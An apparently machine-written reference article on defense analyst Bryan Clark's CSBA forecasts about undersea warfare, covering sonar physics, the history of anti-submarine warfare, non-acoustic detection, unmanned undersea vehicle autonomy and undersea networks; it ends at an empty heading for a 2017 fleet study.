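# Bryan Clark's CSBA work on undersea warfare and unmanned vehicles

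## Bryan Clark, CSBA and how submarines were hunted before 2015

Bryan Clark is an American defense analyst and retired Navy submariner who writes about how navies find submarines and how submarines escape them. In January 2015 he published *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare*, a short report forecasting that faster computers would make quiet submarines easier to find and that unmanned vehicles would take over some of the submarines' riskier work. He based the forecast on his reading of the history of anti-submarine warfare (ASW), which involves finding, tracking, driving off or sinking submarines.

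Clark served in submarines first as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, and was chief engineer and operations officer at the Navy's nuclear power training unit. He worked on the Navy's headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, as a civilian after retiring from military service in 2007, and led studies in its Assessment Division. He then became special assistant to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and helped develop Navy strategy. He joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in 2013 and left in 2019. He now directs a defense technology center at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

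CSBA is a nonprofit research institute that began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project. Foundations, companies and governments pay for its work. The sponsors that CSBA lists for the five years to 2026 include the US Navy, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the defense ministries of Japan and Taiwan, the Submarine Industrial Base Council, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Huntington Ingalls. Some of these organizations buy or sell the kinds of vessel that Clark writes about. The list gives no amounts and does not go back to 2015, but DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was a sponsor that year. It paid for *What It Takes to Win* (2015), a longer study in which Clark and his CSBA colleague John Stillion, a former Air Force officer, set out the history in detail.

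### Passive and active sonar

Seawater stops most of the signals that searchers use in the air. Light travels tens of meters under water and very-low-frequency radio about 10 meters, according to a naval textbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Sound travels much farther, so navies hunt submerged submarines mainly with sonar.

Sonar operators can detect a submarine when its signal stands out enough from the background noise. DOSITS's *SONAR Equation*, a page on an educational site about underwater sound, expresses this as a sum in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 6 decibels correspond to a doubling of sound pressure. For passive sonar, which listens for the noise that a submarine makes, the sum is:

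signal-to-noise ratio = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine. TL, the transmission loss, is the weakening of the sound on its way to the listener. NL is the background noise at the receiver, and AG, the array gain, is the share of that noise that a large receiver shuts out by listening in one direction. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so the sound weakens twice:

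signal-to-noise ratio = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG)

Here SL is the loudness of the searcher's own pulse, and TS, the target strength, measures how strongly the hull reflects it. The submarine's noise does not appear in this second equation.

Suppose that a passive sonar can just hear a submarine at 20 kilometers, and that engineers then cut the submarine's noise by 6 decibels. To hear it as well as before, the sonar needs 6 decibels less transmission loss. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions ("spherical spreading"), the loss is 20 log R, where R is the range in meters. The new range therefore follows from

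20 log (R₂/R₁) = −6, so R₂/R₁ = 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5

and the sonar now hears the submarine only at 10 kilometers. An active sonar that could pick up an echo at 20 kilometers still picks it up at 20, because no term in its equation has changed. To halve that range, the engineers would have to take 12 decibels off the target strength.

The rule changes over long distances in real oceans because sound cannot keep spreading upward and downward. DOSITS's passive-sonar example switches after 5 kilometers to cylindrical spreading, where the loss grows only as 10 log R. There, a 6-decibel cut reduces the range to a quarter, so quieting reduces long-range listening the most. Absorption, which is stronger at high frequencies, lessens the effect.

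DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example* calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 decibels at 10 kilometers for a hypothetical 8,000-hertz active sonar on a destroyer. The result would be the same for a noisy submarine and a silent one, so switching from passive to active sonar can cancel decades of quieting. However, the sound weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, and the pulse reveals the searcher's presence.

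### From radio and radar to listening

Clark divides the past century into periods by the main method hunters used to detect submarines. In both world wars, he argues, the contest took place largely above the water, through radio and radar. Submarines could stay under for only a day or two. They spent most of their time on the surface, where their diesel engines could run, and they depended on radio to find convoys. Their enemies could decode those messages or take bearings on the transmitter, and in the Second World War they could also detect surfaced submarines with radar.

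Each advance worked only until the other side countered it. By spring 1941 British crews could find surfaced U-boats (German submarines) by radar at night. Germany fielded warning receivers in mid-1942, and the Allies then moved to higher radar frequencies that those receivers could not pick up. In 1944 Germany introduced a better receiver, radio messages compressed into short bursts, and the snorkel, a tube through which a submerged submarine could draw air for its diesels. Together these might have ended this cycle of countermeasures. The Type XXI submarine combined all three, but the war ended before Germany could deploy it in useful numbers.

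The second period, that of passive sonar, began with the nuclear submarine. The first one, USS *Nautilus*, never had to surface or snorkel, and in exercises in 1955 it outran and outmaneuvered the ships hunting it. But it was always loud. Owen Cote, a historian of the subject at MIT, explains in *The Third Battle* (2003) that pumps had to push coolant through the reactor whenever it was producing power, and that the low-frequency sound of such machinery carries very far.

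The US Navy built the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) to exploit that kind of sound. It laid lines about 1,000 feet long of underwater microphones on the seabed at the depth of the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that traps low-frequency sound and carries it for thousands of miles. Western Electric installed a test array in the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 the Navy had arrays along both US coasts and off Hawaii. Analysts ashore filtered the sound into narrow frequency bands and looked for the steady tones of particular machines, which sometimes let them detect a submarine across an ocean basin. A detection gave only a rough, often very large, area. Patrol aircraft then searched that area with floating microphones and passed the contact to an American submarine, which followed the Soviet one, sometimes back into its home waters. Some contacts turned out to be merchant ships or marine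 life.

The boundary between the two periods is less sharp than Clark's scheme implies. He writes that passive sonar did little against diesel submarines, because they were nearly silent on battery power and sounded like surface ships when snorkeling. Cote describes a 1952 exercise off Bermuda in which the American submarine *K-1* used passive sonar to track a snorkeling submarine from 30 miles away. The Navy had begun to invest in passive sonar to counter diesel submarines, and the nuclear submarine made that investment far more valuable than anyone had planned.

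The American advantage lasted as long as Soviet submarines stayed noisy. The US Navy had been quieting its own submarines since the start of the 1960s by mounting the machinery on flexible rafts, which reduced the vibration reaching the hull. Soviet leaders learned how exposed their submarines were from a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy man, and then obtained the manufacturing technology to quiet them the same way. Stillion and Clark show that the area SOSUS covered had shrunk sharply by 1978, as calculations of long-range detection would suggest. Cote argues instead that the American advantage remained largely intact until the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines arrived in the mid-1980s. In both accounts, the Soviet Union collapsed before it could deploy enough quiet submarines to test the US Navy's response.

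### Suppressing submarines or sinking them

Clark argues from this history that ASW forces succeeded mainly by making submarines ineffective, and sank them in large numbers only late in each world war. He reasons that a submarine has to move slowly to stay hidden, so it must already be ahead of its target. It also has few defenses against an incoming weapon, and its crew cannot quickly tell whether the weapon will hit. A commander who believes the enemy has found him therefore breaks off, even when the enemy's weapon would probably have missed. According to figures that Stillion and Clark reproduce, a barrage of depth charges destroyed its target only 4 to 7 percent of the time between 1943 and early 1945, yet it regularly drove submarines away.

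The study's best example is the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross on the way from French ports to the Atlantic. British aircraft began a campaign there in January 1942 and for more than a year sank few boats. But U-boat crews responded by crossing submerged, at 3 to 5 knots instead of 14 to 16, and later by staying close to the coast. By mid-1943 these delays had the same effect as removing nearly a quarter of the U-boats at sea, which the study calls "virtual attrition". Convoys had a similar effect. Between August 1942 and January 1943, U-boats sighted fewer than half of 94 North Atlantic convoys and sank 117 of their 3,647 ships, about 3 percent.

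Yearly totals for the whole war, in round figures, give the lesson only partial support.

| Year | Merchant shipping sunk by submarines (million tons) | U-boats lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 1941 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 1942 | 6.3 | 85 |
| 1943 | 2.6 | 240 |
| 1944 | 0.8 | 250 |

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* gives 783 U-boats lost in the war, and the Friends of the Canadian War Museum's *The U-Boat War* (2020) gives 751 out of 1,162 built, but the pattern is the same with either figure. Clark's reading fits 1941 well. Germany had more submarines at sea than in 1940 but sank no more shipping, even though the Allies were destroying only about three boats a month. His reading fits 1942 less well. Stillion and Clark point out that losses off the US East Coast fell quickly once the Navy organized convoys there, even though the escorts had neither radar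 nor good weapons and sank few submarines. But total Allied losses did not peak until November 1942, which suggests that many of the U-boats had found targets elsewhere.

In 1943 shipping losses fell by more than half while U-boat losses nearly tripled, but annual figures cannot show which change caused the other. Stillion and Clark reply that shipping losses were already falling from late 1942, months before sinkings reduced the number of U-boats on patrol. Cote gives most of the credit to long-range aircraft with radar, which closed the last gap in air cover over the Atlantic by spring 1943. These aircraft forced U-boats to dive, and a submerged U-boat could neither keep up with a convoy nor easily call in others. This was suppression in Clark's sense, but the crews dived because the aircraft could kill them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander, likewise ordered his captains to stay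 submerged as long as possible in the Bay of Biscay after U-boat losses there had risen sharply. Stillion and Clark accept this point, writing that virtual attrition "requires the threat of actual attrition".

Shipbuilding also played a part, separate from sinking or suppressing U-boats. According to ww2sunkenships.ca's *The Month the Tonnage War was Lost*, American yards were already replacing ships faster than Germany could sink them before the Allies destroyed 41 U-boats in May 1943.

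Cote's account of the First World War is closer to Clark's. Escorts in 1917 and 1918 destroyed few submarines, but they forced them to submerge after the first attack, and the rest of the convoy usually got away. The two disagree about cost. Clark presents suppression as the cheaper course, while Cote counts about 875 British escorts with sonar, 41 escort carriers and 300 patrol aircraft against a peak of 240 operational U-boats, and concludes that the cost of controlling the sea was rising much faster than the cost of contesting it. Stillion and Clark's own figures support Cote's view, since waiting for convoys to assemble and unload cut the rate of transport to Europe by about 30 percent. The evidence supports the narrower lesson that a navy can protect its shipping before it can sink many submarines, provided it has a large force and its attacks are dangerous enough to be feared.

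Clark applies the lesson to the Cold War in the 1980s. The US Navy had planned to trail Soviet submarines and destroy them when war began. In 1975, 55 American attack submarines and 300 patrol aircraft would have had to destroy 68 Soviet attack and cruise-missile submarines quickly, which Stillion and Clark think was unlikely to work. When Soviet boats grew quieter, the Navy instead sent submarines toward the protected waters where the Soviet Union kept its ballistic-missile submarines. The Soviet Navy responded by holding its best attack submarines back as guards, away from American carriers. This is a plausible case of suppression without combat, but it was never tested in war. *ASW─Will We Ever Learn?*, an essay published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, complains more broadly that the US Navy has never faced the Type XXI or any comparable threat in combat.

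### The position in 2015

Clark believed the end of the Cold War had only postponed the end of the passive-sonar period. For about twenty years few capable foreign submarines went to sea, and the US Navy returned to the listening methods of the 1960s and 1970s. By 2015 Russia's quieter submarines were again deploying regularly, and China kept submarines continuously in the western Pacific. New diesel-electric boats could stay submerged longer because they had better batteries and engines that needed no outside air. Unmanned vehicles were quieter than these submarines. As a vessel's noise falls toward the background level, even a very large passive array has more trouble detecting it.

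Anti-ship cruise missiles made the shorter detection ranges more dangerous. A submarine with torpedoes had to come within about 10 nautical miles of a ship, but one with these missiles could fire from 100 to 150 nautical miles away. Defenders who relied on listening might therefore not hear a quiet submarine until it was close enough to attack.

The same trend also threatened America's own submarines. Clark wrote that each further decibel of quieting was becoming "exponentially more expensive", while faster computers were making it practical to detect submarines by several methods that do not depend on their noise. If rivals adopted these methods, the US Navy would be paying more and more for a kind of stealth that mattered less. He and Stillion thought passive sonar would keep working against older submarines. They also noted that China's submarines were still louder than Russia's, so the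 timing of the shift away from passive sonar depended on how quickly Chinese engineers caught up.

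## The January 2015 report and its forecasts

Clark expected advances in computing to end the passive-sonar period. He writes in the 18-page report that physicists had understood most alternatives to passive sonar for decades, but computers had been too slow to run the detailed ocean models needed to detect the small changes a quiet submarine makes to its surroundings. By 2015 computers could run such models in real time. As processors shrank, he expected that navies would soon be able to put them on ships, aircraft, the seabed and unmanned undersea vehicles (UUVs), which are usually controlled by onboard software.

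Clark thought the new sensors would have a shorter range than anti-ship ballistic missiles, so they would matter most in the littorals, the waters near a coast. A crewed submarine there could no longer rely on being quiet. UUVs would take over the riskiest work because they are harder to detect and should cost less, so commanders would take more risks with them. Scientists and energy companies were also installing seabed sensors that might detect a submarine by accident.

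According to the Naval Submarine League's *Nonacoustic Means of Submarine Detection*, a non-acoustic system must measure a disturbance from a distance and distinguish it from similar natural ones. Faster processors help mainly with the second task, because they cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor.

### The detection methods

Low-frequency active sonar is the best supported of the methods Clark names. Most sonars on ships and submarines transmit between 1,000 and 10,000 hertz, but seawater absorbs much less sound below 1,000 hertz. Tyler's 1992 article *The Emergence of Low-Frequency Active Acoustics as a Critical Antisubmarine Warfare Technology*, which Clark cites, gives a standard formula for this absorption. Over 50 nautical miles, absorption weakens a 5,000-hertz pulse by about 35 decibels each way and a 500-hertz pulse by about 3.

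Lower-frequency sonar gives less precise bearings. A 500-hertz sound wave is about 3 meters long, ten times the length of a 5,000-hertz wave, so a receiver of the same size is about a tenth as precise. Clark expected computers to sharpen the result, much as software enhances a photograph. Tyler describes another problem, reverberation, in which the pulse also echoes off the surface, the seabed and schools of fish. A louder pulse makes those echoes louder too, so the searcher has to use processing to separate them from the submarine's echo. Clark's argument about computing is most plausible for this task.

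The US Navy had given this method high priority since 1985, when it began an urgent search for alternatives to passive sonar. In written answers published in *Game Changers* (2016), the House Armed Services Committee's record of an October 2015 hearing, Clark named two low-frequency sonars, one for a class of small warship and one for civilian-crewed surveillance ships. The Navy still lacked versions for its other warships and unmanned vehicles, as well as long-range weapons to fire at targets the sonars found.

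Ambient-noise detection uses the sound that waves, marine life and earthquakes already make in the sea, so it needs no pulse. A submarine's hull reflects some of this sound and blocks some. If a computer could predict the noise at a given place, the submarine would show up as a difference between the predicted and measured sound. The prediction would have to be very accurate, because the submarine's effect is small and the background changes constantly.

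Clark's only source for this method is a 1996 article in the *UMAP Journal* by Andrew Frey, Joseph Gagnon and J.H. Tart. They were undergraduates, one of them a freshman, and Wake Forest University reported that they developed their solution in four days for a mathematics contest. COMAP's *1996 MCM Problem A* (1996) asked entrants to assume a submarine that makes no noise of its own, and to begin with background noise at one fixed frequency and amplitude. COMAP (1996), a nonprofit that produces mathematics teaching materials, named the team one of four winners on the problem in a contest that drew 393 teams, and explained that such problems have no "correct" answer. The article appeared in the journal's contest edition (Campbell 1996, *UMAP Journal 17.3, Fall 1996*). A good solution to that problem is weak evidence that the method would work in a real ocean, where noise arrives at many frequencies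 at once.

Wake detection means looking for the water that a submarine moves. A submerged submarine pushes up a low hump above itself and trails a V-shaped wake, which spreads no more than 19.5 degrees to either side of its course. Clark cites two works on the subject, a 2013 computer simulation of the waves behind a two-dimensional foil and a master's thesis by a Canadian air force officer, *A Limited Analysis of some Nonacoustic Antisubmarine Warfare Systems* (Daly 1994). The thesis reproduces these estimates of the hump and wake for an Ohio-class submarine, a very large American ballistic-missile boat.

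| Depth (meters) | Speed (knots) | Hump above the submarine (cm) | Wake 100 meters behind (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 12 | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

A commander can nearly erase both effects by slowing down or going deeper, and wind-driven waves are far larger than what remains. Daly thought it "open to question" whether anyone could exploit the effects, and he assumed in his search calculations that a working wake sensor existed. He also expected a coming revolution in computing to help sensors filter out the wind waves and detect the V shape, which is essentially the argument Clark made 21 years later. Computers had improved enormously by 2015, but Clark cites no trial in which one had found a submarine by its wake.

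Earlier specialists had been pessimistic about non-acoustic detection. Stefanick (1988), in *The Nonacoustic Detection of Submarines*, judged that effective systems were unlikely to emerge soon. When GAO's *Navy Research* (1991) reviewed the field for Congress, both the Navy and the Pentagon were funding research, and the Navy wanted devices it could deploy quickly. A year later Tyler wrote that the Navy had pursued these methods aggressively, but that their range was too short for surveillance or even for moderate-range tactical use. Clark relies on Tyler for low-frequency sonar but disagrees with him about the alternatives. These judgments were more than twenty years old in 2015 and cannot show what newer computers could do, but they suggest that slow processors were only part of the problem.

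Clark covers chemical and radioactive traces in one sentence, without citing a source. The idea is that a submarine leaves small amounts of chemicals or radiation in the water, and better processing would make instruments more sensitive to them. But currents dilute the trace, and it shows where the submarine has been, so the searcher still has to follow it to the submarine.

Lasers and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) would work like active sonar, by bouncing light off the hull. The fraction of light that survives the trip down and back is

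e^(−2ar)

where *a* measures how strongly the water absorbs light, per meter, and *r* is the submarine's depth in meters. In very clear water *a* is about 0.02, so about 0.03 percent of the light survives a trip to 200 meters and back. Daly calculates that a powerful, narrow beam could still find a submarine at about that depth. In murkier water, with *a* at 0.06, the same loss occurs at 67 meters. Shallow coastal water leaves a submarine less room to dive out of reach, but it is also usually murkier.

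Clark writes that older systems worked only at wavelengths that water absorbs strongly, and that new lasers and LEDs could be tuned to better ones. Daly's history casts doubt on this. In 1967, during a mine-hunting experiment off Florida, a laser detected a submerged American submarine by chance. The laser's wavelength was about 531 nanometers, within the band where coastal water is clearest. The small area a laser could search seems to have been a bigger obstacle than its wavelength. A Russian airborne laser reportedly swept a strip only 100 meters wide, and Daly estimates that an aircraft carrying it would need more than 120 hours, on average, to find one submarine in an area 40 nautical miles square.

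### Countermeasures

The same computing would also help submarines hide. Against passive sonar, Clark expected them to deploy decoys and to emit sound that hides their own noise. He describes this second technique both as drowning out the noise and as working like noise-canceling headphones, but these are different methods. Drowning out covers the noise with more sound, while canceling transmits an inverted copy of the noise so that the two waves add up to nothing. Canceling requires precise timing, because if the inverted wave is a sixth of a cycle late, the listener hears the noise at full strength.

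Against active sonar, a submarine could jam the searcher's receiver, as aircraft jam radar, or have a UUV jam it from another location. It could also try to cancel the echo. *The New 'Battleship'* (2015), an Australian article in The National Interest, recalls its author's argument at a conference in 2000 that low-frequency sonar would force submarines to cancel echoes pulse by pulse. Clark does not estimate whether submarines or the forces searching for them would gain more from better computers, although he assumes in his forecast for the littorals that the searchers would.

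### The submarine as an aircraft carrier

Clark compares the submarine of 2015 to a fighter aircraft, which enters dangerous areas itself, and the submarine of the future to an aircraft carrier, which launches other craft from a distance. Crewed submarines would wait about 200 nautical miles from a hostile shore and launch unmanned craft to go closer, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015). The submarines would be at the center of a "family of undersea systems", Clark's term for crewed submarines, UUVs and seabed devices designed to work together. Because they would have to carry vehicles, decoys and communications equipment, he thought the next generation might need to be considerably larger than the Virginia class, the Navy's newest attack submarines.

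At the October hearing, Clark suggested fitting an extra payload section to all of the next batch of Virginia-class submarines. The Navy planned to fit it to only half of them. Clark was not the first to suggest using submarines as carriers. *Are we having the right submarine debate?*, an article on the Australian defense blog The Strategist, mentions wargames in which players proposed underwater carriers for drones, and adds that the concept was not new even then.

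The comparison is weakest on speed. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers 200 nautical miles in 24 minutes. Clark told Congress that submarines and UUVs have to stay below about 15 knots to remain quiet. At that speed, a UUV would need more than 13 hours for the same trip. A submarine that stays offshore is safer, but it responds much more slowly to events near the coast.

Undersea battle networks were meant to make up for some of this distance. In such a network, one vessel or sensor can act on what another detects. Clark's example in Defense News' *Undersea Technologies Are Threat, Opportunity* (2015) is a cruise missile that drops a small torpedo near a submarine 100 or 200 miles away. Existing ship-launched anti-submarine rockets reached about 12 miles. He conceded that the torpedo would probably miss, but expected it to suppress the submarine, which might need days to regain its stealth.

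### What Clark forecast

The report contains no probabilities, no model and few dates. Its main forecasts also vary in how firmly Clark words them.

| Forecast | Clark's wording | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Large UUVs can operate for one to two months | "expected" | Within two years (January 2017) |
| UUVs replace crewed submarines in coastal intelligence, land-attack and anti-ship missions near hostile shores | "increasingly" | None |
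| UUVs cost less than crewed submarines | "should" | None |
| Crewed submarines become hosts and coordinators | "likely" | None |
| Submarines grow considerably larger than the Virginia class | "may" | Next generation |
| Battle networks link undersea sensors and weapons | "will" | None |
| A new method replaces passive sonar as the main one | "may" | First half of the century |

Only the endurance forecast has both a number and a near deadline. Clark's source for it is an *Aviation Week* article from April 2012, almost three years before his report. The cost forecast is easy to meet if it compares one UUV with one nuclear submarine. Comparing the cost of doing the same job would be more useful, because one submarine can do many jobs that would each need their own UUV, but Clark does not make that comparison.

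The forecast about detection is the hardest to prove wrong. Clark names low-frequency active sonar, non-acoustic detection, or "some other previously unexploited technique", which together cover almost everything except passive sonar, so the forecast fails only if passive sonar is still the main method in 2050.

His evidence about rivals is also thin. He writes that they were "likely pursuing" the new sensors, and cites the Pentagon's 2014 report on China's military to support his claim that others could now acquire undersea technology more easily. Some of this was unavoidable because governments usually classify data from specific systems, as Daly notes, so a public report could not have cited the best evidence on either side.

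### Reception in 2015

Early American coverage stayed fairly close to the report. Breaking Defense opened by saying that the oceans were becoming more transparent, but also quoted Clark's view that vessels without stealth would fare far worse than those with it. Fox News carried a Military.com story under the headline *U.S. Undersea Dominance is in Jeopardy*, in which Navy officials responded that the service was doing all it could to keep its advantage.

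The report drew more attention in Australia, where the government was planning to buy 12 new submarines. In May, The New Daily published *Australian subs 'will be obsolete in five years'* (2015), but the five-year figure in the headline does not appear in Clark's quoted remarks. He had told Australian television that American submarines would probably lose the ability to operate with impunity near other countries in the next 10 to 20 years. That forecast puts the change between 2025 and 2035, a date range the report does not give. He also said that submarines might survive as mother ships for unmanned craft, and he named two weaknesses of those craft, limited battery life and the lack of a person accountable for firing a weapon.

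The National Interest observed in June that Australian coverage had focused on the claim that drones would make submarines obsolete. It added that Clark took no position on whether the new technologies would change the overall balance between submarines and the forces that hunt them. This is slightly too generous, because Clark did warn that American dominance could come to a "surprisingly abrupt close" if the Navy failed to adapt. Fallon (2015), writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, read the report more soberly, judging that UUVs were too slow and small to replace crewed submarines soon but could take over routine and dangerous tasks.

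The most substantial objection concerned scale. In August a member of the Australian government's defense advisory panel argued in The Strategist's *Defence White Paper FAQs* (2015) that no navy could watch wide areas of ocean with sensitive enough sensors, connect them all, and respond to every detection when many would be false. A network that checked 100,000 patches of sea an hour and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 240 false alarms a day even with no submarine present. The panelist expected navies to concentrate their best sensors around bases, straits and groups of warships, which would still end the old practice of approaching an enemy's strongholds. The National Interest added that longer detection ranges would make it harder to tell whose submarine had been found, in a region expected to have more than 300 submarines by 2030.

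Clark held a similar view. He told the House Armed Services Committee in October that the new technologies "will not make the oceans transparent", probably ever, and would not erode American dominance overnight. He forecast that submarines would lose safe access to some defended coasts but could still hide in the open ocean. The headlines did not change much, and in April 2016 Wright (2016) cited his report in a *Sydney Morning Herald* story titled *Australia's New $50 Billion French Submarines Could Be Obsolete*.

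## Autonomy, sensor networks and fleet plans, October 2015 to 2020

On October 27, 2015, Clark testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee beside his former boss Michael Connor, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the Navy's submarine force. The hearing record contains Clark's fullest account of how UUVs would make decisions and communicate.

The Navy already used such vehicles, mostly for simple work. Connor estimated it had a couple of hundred, including wave-powered gliders that measure ocean conditions, and probably more than 50 for mine hunting. Earlier that year, a submarine had launched and recovered UUVs on an operational mission for the first time.

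### What a UUV can decide alone

Radio signals at the frequencies US forces use most travel only a few feet through seawater, so operators cannot steer a submerged UUV the way a pilot on the ground steers a Predator aircraft. The UUV has to act largely on its own. Clark thought the software for this was improving quickly. Many new UUVs could already choose missions from a prioritized list and change their plans in response to new information. He expected poor sensing to limit UUVs more than software would, because even a UUV with excellent software may be able to determine another vessel's location and type only roughly.

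A UUV needs only a rough idea of its surroundings for some tasks. Clark's examples were traveling to a set place, avoiding ships and debris, surveying the seabed, laying mines and attacking a fixed target that planners had defined in advance. To attack a ship or submarine, a UUV would need to be much more certain of what it had found. Clark expected that it would often hold its fire and miss opportunities to attack.

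Representative Michael Conaway of Texas objected that a submarine's crew cannot see outside either. Clark agreed, but said that a submarine commander makes decisions on uncertain data every day and is accountable for the results, which a machine cannot be. He suggested that a UUV could send a description of the situation to a nearby submarine, where an officer would decide whether to fire.

This reply shifts the argument from sensing to who is responsible for a mistake. Better sonar might eventually solve the sensing problem, but some uncertainty would always remain. Clark returned to the question of responsibility in a 2016 article, writing that commanders may not want to hand it to a control system "or its programmer". He did not consider that a navy could hold the officer who sends out the UUV responsible, much as it does an officer who orders a minefield to be laid.

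Mines are hard to place in Clark's division of tasks because laying one requires little judgment, but an active mine may later attack a ship without anyone's approval. In 2016 the only mines he listed among the payloads that UUVs could lay on their own were "inactive mines", presumably so that a person would decide when to arm them.

Connor also expected crewed submarines to remain at the center of any use of lethal force under water. He said the Navy had policy work to do before it armed UUVs, since an armed aircraft usually sends live video to a person and a UUV often cannot. But he was keener than Clark to give the job of searching to unmanned systems. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Vice Admiral (retired) Michael J. Connor*, Connor (2015) wrote that they should largely take over search and be cheap enough that losing one was not a crisis.

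The Navy had traditionally assigned a person to review the sound from each sensor, which would become a problem with large numbers of sensors. Connor therefore wanted to invest first in machine learning that could recognize changes in the surrounding noise with little human help, though he acknowledged that earlier attempts at automatic classification had failed. Clark would have spent any additional money on completing and demonstrating the network that connected the vehicles.

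Clark and Connor disagreed more openly about organization. Cavas (2015), in *Seeking Game Changers in the Underwater World*, reported Clark's proposal that the Navy's undersea warfare offices take charge of all undersea vehicles and systems once they left research. Connor rejected this, arguing that the Navy needed to change its attitude more than its structure. He said technology moved on every two or three years, while a new program could take up to seven years to go from idea to production.

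Connor and Clark both cited delays in a package of mine-hunting equipment for a class of small warship. Connor believed its main vehicle came from a program that was about 20 years old and had yet to deliver a useful capability, although newer UUVs were already working as prototypes in the Persian Gulf. Clark said the Navy could not swap in better vehicles because its test plan did not allow for changes. The example supports Connor's complaint about slow procedures at least as well as it supports Clark's case for reorganizing.

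In 2016 a task force advising the Pentagon questioned the design of the vehicles, arguing that the Navy was treating unmanned systems like submarines, which must always stay hidden. It said large numbers of cheap vehicles could do many more missions, because losing one would kill no one and the others could carry on. Clark also wanted swarms of expendable UUVs less than six inches across, but he assigned much of the work near hostile coasts to large vehicles whose loss would be more serious for the Navy.

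### The undersea battle network

In Clark's network, fiber-optic cables and radio would carry messages at high data rates from bases to the edge of friendly waters, where buoys or seabed stations would convert them into slower sound or light transmissions for the craft beyond. Lasers, LEDs and medium-frequency sound could carry data a few hundred yards at about the speed of a slow internet connection. Low-frequency sound could reach about 100 miles, but at less than 1,000 bits per second.

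Suppose a UUV uses this long-range link to send a 20-kilobyte (160,000-bit) report. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters per second, and 100 miles is about 161,000 meters.

Time to send: 160,000 ÷ 1,000 = 160 seconds

Time to travel: 161,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 107 seconds

The whole report arrives about four and a half minutes after the UUV starts sending it. Since 1,000 bits per second is Clark's upper limit, the real delay would be longer.

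Clark replied that undersea craft can tolerate such delays because they move slowly. None exceeds about 35 knots, and a submarine moving at 15 knots, the limit for staying quiet, would travel 1.1 nautical miles before the report arrived. Commanders could still track their own vehicles and prevent collisions by using a chart that showed each craft as an area of uncertainty instead of a point.

His reply works less well for attacks. If the UUV needs permission to fire, even a very short answer takes another 107 seconds to arrive. By then more than six minutes have passed, and a surface ship moving at 20 knots is two nautical miles from where the UUV reported it. Moving the submarine closer would allow faster messages but would also bring the crew nearer to the danger the UUV was meant to spare them. Clark's rule about accountability therefore depends on a good link in a situation where the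 link is likely to be poor.

Sending sound can also reveal the sender. Clark told the subcommittee that a narrow beam, or a signal barely louder than the surrounding ocean, would be hard to intercept. A quieter signal does not carry as far, however, and encryption would protect a message's contents without hiding the transmission.

Relay stations on the seabed would extend the network. The Navy was developing one about the size of a shipping container, where UUVs could recharge, download data and leave messages. Other UUVs, which Clark called "data mules", would physically carry the data to a cable connection and could also recharge the station. A UUV moving at 5 knots would take about 17 hours to cover 100 miles, but if it carried one terabyte, it would deliver an average of more than 100 million bits per second, over 100,000 times the rate of the acoustic link. Because of the delay, such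 a system would suit recordings from a long survey but not warnings of an attack.

Clark considered most of the components mature. The main gap was software to combine messages that arrived at very different speeds and after different delays. He complained that the Navy was funding the research but not testing whole networks at sea, and that it had not worked out how to use them. He also warned that the small companies and university laboratories building prototypes could not produce them in large numbers.

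Representative Rick Larsen of Washington asked how anyone could cover so much water. Connor answered that the Navy needed near-perfect knowledge only around straits, important seabed infrastructure and its own carrier groups. Clark added that a few American submarines and UUVs could force an opponent to search a much larger area.

### Cables and nuclear stability

In June 2016, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Clark's *Undersea Cables and the Future of Submarine Competition*. Clark (2016) wrote that about 300 cables carried at least 95 percent of the world's voice and internet traffic, including classified military messages. Better survey equipment and UUVs were making the cables easier to find. In 2013, three divers with hand tools cut the main cable between Egypt and Europe, which reduced Egypt's internet capacity by 60 percent.

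Clark expected "seabed warfare" to follow, in which countries would compete to place sensors, relay stations and weapons on the seabed and to remove their rivals'. UUVs could help with defense by inspecting cables for damage and listening for intruders. Finding an enemy's UUVs would be harder. At the hearing he had pointed out that they are small, are usually made of plastic, and reflect little sound.

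He warned that two dangers could lead to nuclear war. An attacker who cut enough cables might prevent a nuclear-armed country from controlling its weapons or receiving early warning of an attack. That country might then put its weapons on higher alert or strike first. Better detection could also expose the ballistic-missile submarines that many nuclear powers rely on to retaliate, and a country that feared losing them would have less reason to wait in a crisis.

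The first danger requires a large attack. Clark noted that dozens of cable failures a year slow traffic but don't stop it, because operators reroute the data through other cables. He did not estimate how many cables an attacker would have to cut, or how far any country's nuclear command depended on them.

The article is also inconsistent about autonomous missions. Clark proposed that UUVs act alone where a wrong decision would lead only to the loss of the vehicle, and not to deaths or unplanned escalation. One of his examples was attacking enemy cables, but elsewhere in the article he calls such attacks potentially "highly destabilizing", so under his rule they should require a human decision.

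Clark also revised the dates of two of his January 2015 forecasts. He now thought a new main way of finding submarines might arrive "by the 2020s", rather than some time in the first half of the century. He expected UUVs to run for months without refueling within a decade, or by mid-2026. His earlier forecast was that large UUVs would run for one to two months, but much sooner.

### The 2017 fleet study

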